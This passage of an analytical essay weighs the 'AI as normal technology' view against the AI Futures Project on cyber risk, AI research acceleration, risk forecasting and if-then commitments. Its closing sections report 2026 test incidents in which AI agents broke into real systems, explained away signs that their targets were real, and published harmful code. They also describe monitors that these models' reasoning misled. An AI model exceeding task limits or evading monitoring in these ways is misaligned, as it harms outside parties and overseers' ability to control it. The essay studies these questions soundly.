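The framework called for users to state such assumptions but not to monitor them, and nobody attached a measurement or a review date to any of the three. The verdict also rested partly on the absence of known cases in which criminals had used open models to automate the search for flaws, and that kind of evidence appears only after the harm has begun. As foxphilip observes in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in its 2025 edition but described real ones in 2026, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

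Capability tests showed that the assumption of a stable balance was weakening before it failed. The AI Security Institute had tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks, and the first expert-level successes came in 2025. IAPS, a policy institute, also points to a marked jump in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in tests, without waiting for anyone to misuse it.

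The marginal-risk test has been more useful for assessing existing models than for predicting future ones. It helped Epoch AI identify exactly what Mythos Preview added, but it would have given a legislator in 2024 no reason to prepare for such a model. The blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in September 2024 could have made up for this. For example, a completed attack on a simulated network would have been a natural trigger for giving defenders early access, a response that a company had to improvise in April 2026.

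### What would settle the cyber question

To judge whether AI adds to cyber risk, researchers need to know how often attackers get in and how much damage they do. Counts of recorded flaws are not enough, because they rise when defenders work harder.

Contests on realistic networks defended by people could test whether newer models help attackers. Moderately skilled attackers would try to break in with the tools of 2025 and then with a current model, while the defenders had the same model in both rounds. The AI Security Institute says it plans to test models against networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would provide part of this test. If the newer model barely raised the attackers' success rate, the low rating of 2024 would still be right for well-run organisations.

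The other test will happen, planned or not, when anyone can download an open model as capable as Mythos Preview. If break-ins and losses stay roughly level over the following year, defenders will have kept up. If losses climb steeply at clinics, schools and town councils that take months to install security updates, while companies that install them within days are largely unharmed, the marginal risk of open release will be high for the organisations least able to bear it. To tell these outcomes apart, governments need figures on break-ins from before such models are available, but victims often don't report them. A duty to report serious break-ins would have to start now to provide that baseline.

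## How quickly new capabilities change the world

Narayanan and Kapoor expect new AI capabilities to change the world slowly, because hospitals, courts and factories must change how they work before a capability makes much difference. Attackers are an exception, since they can use a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in mid-2025 with the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do and, above all, to improve much faster.

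### Six disputed claims

The AI Futures Project attributes six claims to Narayanan and Kapoor and rejects all of them:

1. Advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.
2. Strict speed limits hold back AI progress.
3. Superintelligence is either meaningless or impossible.
4. People can keep AI safe by controlling it, without aligning it.
5. Policymakers can separate out "speculative" risks and give them low priority.
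6. Nobody needs to prepare yet for dangers that are still far off.

The list makes some of their positions sound more extreme than they are. For instance, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may increase indefinitely, and mainly object to ranking intelligence on a single scale. The AI Futures Project is unsure how much the third disagreement matters. It calls Narayanan and Kapoor roughly 75% allies, since both teams want transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

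The deepest disagreement is about AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project expects self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce models that can overcome most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The first two claims therefore matter most, because slow diffusion or slow progress would leave time to deal with the other four.

### Cautious institutions and bold users

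Much of the evidence for slow diffusion in "AI as Normal Technology" comes from tools that institutions buy, such as the sepsis predictor that failed in hospitals. The AI Futures Project regards such tools as outdated products of the 2010s. To adopt one, a hospital's medical director had to consult colleagues, pay the developer millions of dollars, hire IT experts to connect the tool and send doctors to training sessions, whereas a doctor can just open ChatGPT.

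Many professionals already use AI in high-stakes work, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that safety concerns would keep diffusion slow there. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One of the project's members, a doctor, types in a treatment plan and asks whether anything is missing. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and in a survey of government employees, 51% used it daily or several times a week.

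Surveys like these measure how many people use AI but not how much it changes their work. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point with their figures on working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It also suggests that a White House aide could have got President Trump's 2025 tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. Four popular models gave a similar formula when asked, but the government denied using AI, so the example shows only that this could happen.

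The AI Futures Project concludes that the boldest adopters determine how quickly AI changes the world. It is most concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can start using them before anyone else. In the group's scenario, they use AI to build better AI, and later use that better AI to bypass slower institutions.

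Whether the boldest adopters matter most depends on what is being predicted. National productivity is an average, so a few enthusiastic doctors barely affect it. A law firm that uses AI to halve its prices can force its rivals to follow, but courts don't face that competitive pressure. The pace of AI research depends on a handful of companies, so how the average hospital uses AI is irrelevant to it.

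Informal use also changes little about the organisation where it happens. A doctor who checks a plan with ChatGPT still sees one patient at a time in a hospital with the same staff and rules. The surveys do not show hospitals or courts reorganising around AI, as factories eventually did around electric motors. The AI Futures Project makes a good case that people take up AI quickly, but its case that the effects also spread quickly is weaker.

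### Learning from fewer examples

Narayanan and Kapoor think the real world limits how fast AI can learn, as it did with self-driving cars. New knowledge in medicine or economics often requires experiments on people or organisations, and societies will not allow AI developers to run as many of those as they like.

The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only 10 or 20 hours of practice, so the need to learn on real roads can't be why self-driving cars have been so slow to develop. The group blames poor data efficiency, meaning that the software learned too little from each example. It sees no reason for data efficiency to stop improving at the human level. ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day from which a more data-efficient system could learn about people.

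A commenter on the AI Futures Project post, who has taught people to ride motorcycles, doubts the comparison with teenagers. To turn right, a rider must first steer slightly left, yet pupils do this without anyone explaining it and often without noticing. The commenter suspects that people have most of the skill before their first lesson, perhaps from evolution. If so, far more learning went into a human driver than the hours of practice.

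Better data efficiency would also help some fields more than others. An AI might need fewer drug trials, or choose better ones, but a trial that measures five-year survival still takes five years. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check an answer within seconds, so the two teams may both be right about different kinds of work.

Past progress doesn't clearly favour the AI Futures Project here. Patel and Han trained small models for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), using different combinations of datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han measured computing rather than the number of examples, so their results bear only indirectly on data efficiency. But the results suggest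 that developers gained more from finding better text than from improving model designs and training methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate AI research gradually. They also warn that researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. The AI Futures Project agrees that the change will be gradual, in the sense that it will have no sudden jump, but points out that a smooth exponential curve can still become very steep. Whether the change is gradual therefore matters less than how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

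### What both teams expected in 2025

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of their opponents and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They had looked for firm disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any.

Their agreement depends on the idea of strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both teams think AI will be broadly normal until it reaches that level. They also agree that if strong AGI were in use within a decade, it would not be normal at all, and the normal technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because it would need long practice in the real world.

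Both teams thought that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* team only narrowly expected this, as its three members' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

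The rest of the Asterisk statement concerns policy. Both teams consider alignment unsolved and oppose giving AI control of critical systems. They want independent audits, and they want governments to have enough expertise to follow the industry. They also agree that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, though they disagree about how likely it is.

### Faster progress at OpenAI and Anthropic

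The first evidence from 2026 concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure the result by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between for the next piece of text. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the model's loss. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he wants AI companies to use the measure in shared safety standards.

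METR, a non-profit that tests AI models' abilities, analysed 13 of the models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Nine months of progress at the 2026 rate equals more than five years at the earlier rate.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks the break has an ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from about March 2026 then incorporated two years of human research at once. Two years at the old rate would lower loss by only 0.044, while nine months at the new rate implies a drop of roughly 0.117. But gw also thinks OpenAI used spare computing power to train several larger models in quick succession, which could explain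 the rest of the drop.

Lower loss doesn't translate directly into ability, either. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have also noted that two broad indexes of ability show no such break.

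The evidence from Anthropic bears more directly on the two teams' dispute. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

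These estimates are rough. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

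### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

If AI did double the pace of progress, Anthropic's researchers must be working far more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, and compute still does. For the total to double from two units to four, better methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast.

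Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

pace of better methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, since √9 = 3. Cotra puts the figure at about ten, because ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

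Such reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic says that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code quality is one reason for caution. In a March study included in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test.

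Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that experiment compute stays the same. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas will want more computers to test them on. Tadepalli uses a similar model:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Under this model, progress would triple if labour alone grew about 7.4 times, or if labour and the compute used for experiments both tripled. Once the extra compute is counted, Tadepalli finds that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that is separate from compute for experiments. Tadepalli's result depends on how much Anthropic actually expanded its experiments.

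The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The post notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later, in which case AI assistants may have had little to do with the speedup. Epoch AI also dates an acceleration across the industry to the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures shows no acceleration, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task.

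A one-off benefit would leave Anthropic progressing at a steady, higher speed, whereas AI-driven research should keep accelerating as the models improve. One year of data is too little to tell the two explanations apart.

Even if METR is right about AI's share, an explosion of progress need not follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the finding rules out the strongest versions of the claim that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from helping. But the shortage could still start to matter later, and some better methods may work only in larger models. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

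### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its rate without AI, which puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

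Between April and November 2025, the three *AI 2027* forecasters pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75%. By April 2026 they had brought their dates forward again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

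Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, and this team deserves credit for publishing each revision. But the November shift relied more on METR's report than on anything else, and outsiders can see only part of that report. Three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The team is therefore using a model that has just made a large error, though the team adjusted it to fit the new data and checked it against simpler methods.

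Narayanan and Kapoor draw their reason for separating technical from social forecasts from the predictions Kokotajlo published in 2021 for the years up to 2026. They call the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but think he got the direction of the social effects mostly wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded.

### Solved problems and missing jobs

One prediction that the two teams shared may already be out of date because of a result in mathematics. In explaining OpenAI's loss figures, gw refers to an OpenAI model that solved "NS", apparently the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for moving fluids.

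If the model did most of the work itself, AI can already make important discoveries, at least where the work is reasoning and the result can be checked by a computer or an expert. The teams had not expected this to happen by early 2029. It would seriously weaken the view that AI cannot go far beyond what people already know. It would weaken the argument about real-world experiments less, because a proof doesn't require patients, factories or a regulator's permission.

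The labour market has changed much less, which even Derek Thompson accepted when he argued for extraordinary rules. Young workers may be an exception. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford have found that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment has weakened among the youngest workers and held up better among more experienced ones.

This pattern fits slow diffusion fairly well. Employers can stop hiring beginners without reorganising, but they would have to change how they work to replace experienced staff. The pattern also shows that slow change can be painful in ways that layoff counts miss, because those counts don't include young people who never get a first job.

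Spending on AI has risen faster than employment has changed. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. Customers evidently find the models useful, which supports the AI Futures Project's view of how fast AI is spreading. But companies can spend heavily on a tool for years before it changes how many people they employ.

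As of December 2026, the evidence favors the AI Futures Project on capability and Narayanan and Kapoor on jobs. Neither result settles the other question, because the "normal technology" thesis allows for very fast technical progress, and the AI Futures Project never claimed that the economy would change much before AI could do most AI research work.

### What would count against each side

Because both views allow for fast progress and slow social change for a while, the useful tests are those on which they differ:

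| Subject | Evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor | Evidence against the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Progress keeps accelerating although computing power grows no faster than before | AI does more of the research each year, but progress stays at a steady speed |
| Science that needs experiments | AI makes major medical advances with far fewer trials than people would need | AI excels at proofs and code but barely shortens research on patients |
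| Jobs | Employers replace experienced staff on a large scale within a year or two of AI matching them | Years after AI matches experts at most office work, employment and productivity still follow their old trends |
| Strong AGI | It is in wide use by 2035 | No superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, and nobody has substantially slowed development |

The AI Futures Project could blame a slowdown if the forecast in its last test fails, so it should specify in advance how long a delay would count as substantial. Missing the date would also be only moderate evidence against the group's wider view, since the group calls 2027 likely rather than certain.

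Narayanan and Kapoor can also avoid refutation, because their core claim is so weak that hardly any result could contradict it. The joint statement helps by naming a result that would count as failure, but a reader who waits until strong AGI is in use will learn the answer too late to prepare. The first row could give a warning years earlier.

To apply that test, outsiders would need to know how much computing power a company uses for experiments and how much of the research its models do. METR had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its public report, although both teams had agreed a year earlier that news of rapid progress must reach the public quickly.

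## How to decide about harms that have no precedent

More openness about AI research would help outsiders judge how fast AI is improving. It would help them less in estimating the chance that people lose control of an advanced system, because that has never happened on a catastrophic scale. The marginal-risk test doesn't help much either. Researchers can compare fraud committed with a model to fraud committed without one, but the baseline for loss of control is zero because it can't happen without an AI system. The marginal risk is therefore the whole risk, and researchers have no past cases from which to estimate it.

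Many people put a number on the risk anyway. If the chance that AI causes human extinction within a few decades were 10%, preventing it would be a priority for any government. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They don't object to academics or companies making these forecasts, but they think a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster's guess is not enough justification.

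### Three routes to a probability

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. This inductive method needs a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. Forecasters can often find one even for unusual political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, they could look at past failed negotiations or at countries that had left international agreements. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these cases is relevant to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

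Deaths that AI has already caused are no better a guide. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects that extrapolating from them would give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would reflect current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

The deductive approach starts from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power a humanlike AI would need, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

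That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%; a quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. The skilled forecasters' median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation about what a superintelligent system might do, unsupported by quantitative models.

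Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record shows whom to trust, and use a thought experiment to explain why. One forecaster always gives an event's true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every smaller risk. Suppose the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They would need about a hundred million forecasts before the first forecaster was 95% likely to have the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The second forecaster is wrong about only 1% of events, and luck on the rest affects the scores far more than those small errors do.

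Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks. If 1,000 rare events have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five will happen, but a forecaster who doubles each probability will have predicted ten. A tournament of rare events could therefore reveal the habit. The better argument against relying on track records is that such a tournament could not show that skill at predicting floods or coups carries over to AI.

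Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rules also barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating a risk, but can penalize them severely for underestimating it. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say there are also reasons to suspect underestimates, but they find those less persuasive and leave them out.

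### Doubt about the number applies in both directions

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful and can inform policy. Hickman disclosed that she worked for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Governments use expert judgement about events they have never seen. Nuclear regulators, for example, have asked panels of engineers how likely a reactor's containment is to fail in a severe accident. But engineers can break such an accident into steps and test many of the parts, so their judgements are better supported than a guess about superintelligence.

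A government that declines to estimate the risk from frontier models still has to decide whether to regulate them. If it leaves them alone, it is acting as if the risk were too small, or the remedies too poor, to justify a rule. One reader made this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they could distrust all estimates of the risk yet also write that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

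Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people. The law professor Paul Ohm agrees, writing in a 2026 review for Jotwell that the phrase "normal technology" puts the burden on those who predict something unprecedented. This is a reasonable principle for a free society, but it only determines who must argue first and does not reduce the danger. People who might be harmed could also ask the developers of a risky product to justify themselves.

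According to another comment on the essay, a government choosing a policy needs to know how much that policy would reduce the risk, and even a better forecast of the overall probability of disaster would not show this. With climate change, economists can compare a policy with a world that does nothing about emissions. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

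The two sides come closest to agreeing on precautions that impose little burden. In their May 2026 essay on extraordinary government intervention, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted if the justification is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how burdensome the precaution is.

### When the probability changes the decision

A simple test shows how cost matters. A government should adopt a rule now, rather than never, if

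probability of the harm × share of the harm prevented × size of the harm > cost of the rule

Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage (all the policy numbers in this example are invented). Compulsory testing and incident reports would cost $0.5 billion and prevent 10% of the damage. Licensing would cost $100 billion and prevent 40%. A long halt to frontier development would cost $2 trillion and prevent 80%. The table gives the expected damage that each rule would prevent.

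| Probability of the catastrophe | Testing and reports (cost $0.5 billion) | Licensing (cost $100 billion) | Long halt (cost $2 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| 3% | $30 billion | $120 billion | $240 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $400 billion | $800 billion |
| Worth its cost above | 0.05% | 2.5% | 25% |

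Anyone whose estimate lies between 0.1% and 10% should want the testing and reject the halt, so they have no need to agree on a number for either. Licensing is different. At the AI experts' median of 3% it is worth its cost, and at the skilled forecasters' 0.38% it prevents only about $15 billion of damage and is a bad bargain. (The tournament asked about extinction, a far greater harm, so its figures serve here only as a range of opinion.)

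The share of harm prevented matters as much as the probability of catastrophe, but people argue about it less. If licensing prevented only 10% of the damage, it would be worth its cost only if the probability were above 10%. Ohm reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that laws written now would target the wrong things, which in this example would put the share close to zero. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, the share is negative, and a higher probability of catastrophe would make licensing look worse. Much of their case against restrictions therefore rests on a prediction about policy, which needs evidence as much as forecasts of catastrophe do.

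Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent and treat the loss as practically infinite. Any rule with the slightest chance of helping then passes the test, whatever its drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. A finite estimate of the loss avoids this problem, though nobody has a precise one.

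So far the government has had to choose between acting now and never acting. It could also wait for a clear warning, such as a serious accident that does limited damage, and introduce licensing then. Suppose a warning comes only if the danger is real, and that when it comes in time, licensing works as well as it would have worked earlier. The expected gain from waiting is then

probability of the harm × chance of a timely warning × (damage prevented − cost of the rule)

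With licensing, the last term is $4 trillion minus $100 billion, or $3.9 trillion.

| Probability of the catastrophe | Net gain from licensing now | Waiting, 10% chance of a timely warning | Waiting, 50% chance | Waiting, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$96 billion | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 1% | −$60 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion | $35 billion |
| 3% | $20 billion | $12 billion | $59 billion | $105 billion |
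| 10% | $300 billion | $39 billion | $195 billion | $351 billion |

If the probability of catastrophe is 1% or below, waiting is better however unreliable the warning is. At 3%, the government should license now only if the chance of a timely warning is below about 17%, and at 10% it should if that chance is below about 77%. Two people who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about licensing because one of them trusts the warning more. False alarms or a legislature that takes years to respond would make waiting less attractive than it looks here.

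Better warnings are valuable even to a sceptic. If testing and incident reports raised the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 70%, that alone would be worth about $0.8 billion at a 0.1% probability of the harm, which is more than the testing and reports cost. At a 3% probability, it would be worth about $23 billion.

### If-then commitments

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to decide in advance how to respond to warnings. An if-then commitment names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that a developer must have ready once a model reaches it. In a second paper that December, Karnofsky (2024) specified that the developer would delay deployment if necessary. The capability might be guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and the safeguards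 might be filters that block such requests and strong protection against theft of the model's weights.

Karnofsky thought that even the most powerful models at the time could not pose catastrophic risks, but that this might change quickly and unpredictably. The commitments would let companies and governments prepare without slowing development unnecessarily. Someone who thinks the capability will never arrive would give up very little by agreeing to a safeguard that others expect to need next year.

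Academics on both sides of the dispute have backed some form of if-then commitment. The 17 scholars who demanded strong evidence in 2024 also wanted a blueprint of conditional responses. Bengio and colleagues wanted rules that tighten automatically as AI improves, and the online post *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* cites their paper in support of a treaty built on if-then commitments. The discussion of that post contains two objections. The first is that countries might race to the point of danger and then be unable to stop. The second is that nobody has explained exactly how countries would check one another's compliance.

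A trigger can also be met without anyone responding. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines commitments a careful person might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI seems deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. AI models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should pause now, as if they had made those commitments.

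Since nobody made that promise, the post cannot show that companies break such commitments. "What looks like" deception is also a poor trigger, because a harmless mistake in a laboratory could set it off. But the post shows how people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. Real commitments can also be loosened. The safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, allow weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without equivalent protection.

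Wording the trigger precisely would help, as would having someone outside the company decide whether it has been met. Even then, tests may miss the capability, and developers would carry on in good faith because they would have no evidence that they should stop.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into real computer systems during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three similar incidents after searching 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth, from January, in records that the first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

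All four incidents happened in security exercises built by the same outside company. In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation.

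Anthropic changed its view in a longer assessment in September. It now regards the behaviour as misaligned because the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise a real system.

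Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it continued. Anthropic found no sign in any incident that a model had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal of its own.

One reading is that these were ordinary engineering failures. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented, and suggests that Congress require companies to report incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan also see mainly a security problem, and reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would identify specific dangers, with cyberattacks as the most urgent, and build defences against each. A July article in Lawfare criticised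 OpenAI for presenting its incident as something other than negligence or a badly configured test. A company may well prefer to attribute an incident to its model's remarkable capability rather than to its own carelessness.

The failures also seem fixable. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, and that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. It is also partly reassuring that most of the tens of thousands of incidents covered in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* are not known to have caused harm, according to an Axios report that Marcus (2026) cites there, though he asks about the rest.

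People who fear catastrophe see the attack on Hugging Face as an early form of what they predicted. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that it shows alignment falling behind capability, and that a model able to escape a test could eventually copy its own weights to another computer. Thezvi's newsletter post *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* quotes Justin Bullock calling the incident one of the first real cases of a "loss-of-control scenario". It also blames OpenAI for leaving the agents without human monitoring for days, so reading the incident as a loss of control is compatible with reading it as a failure of human oversight.

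An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to explain as a configuration error, because the institute had deliberately given agents internet access for a security test. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and used that access to act against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. The fixes were ordinary engineering, and the institute resumed most testing around the start of October.

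*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who applied it to accidents that complex systems make almost inevitable. The term is less comforting than it sounds, because if such accidents are inevitable, better configuration will make them rarer but won't end them. How much harm they do will depend on what the agents can do by then.

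The direct causes were mostly ordinary, and even the training of Mythos 5 involved a familiar product decision. Anthropic left out some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because employees found the resulting version more usable. It now considers this a mistake. The incidents are good evidence that capable agents sometimes ignore limits to finish a task, but weak evidence that agents will seek power or resist correction, since Anthropic looked for goals beyond the task and found none. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% has reason to raise that estimate somewhat, but these cases don't show by how much.

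### Whether a warning would come in time

Anthropic's checks before release did not predict misbehaviour as severe as these incidents, and the January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. One of the company's monitoring systems, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat nothing as real. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

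Monitoring may get harder. Developers often use one AI model to check another's actions and chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

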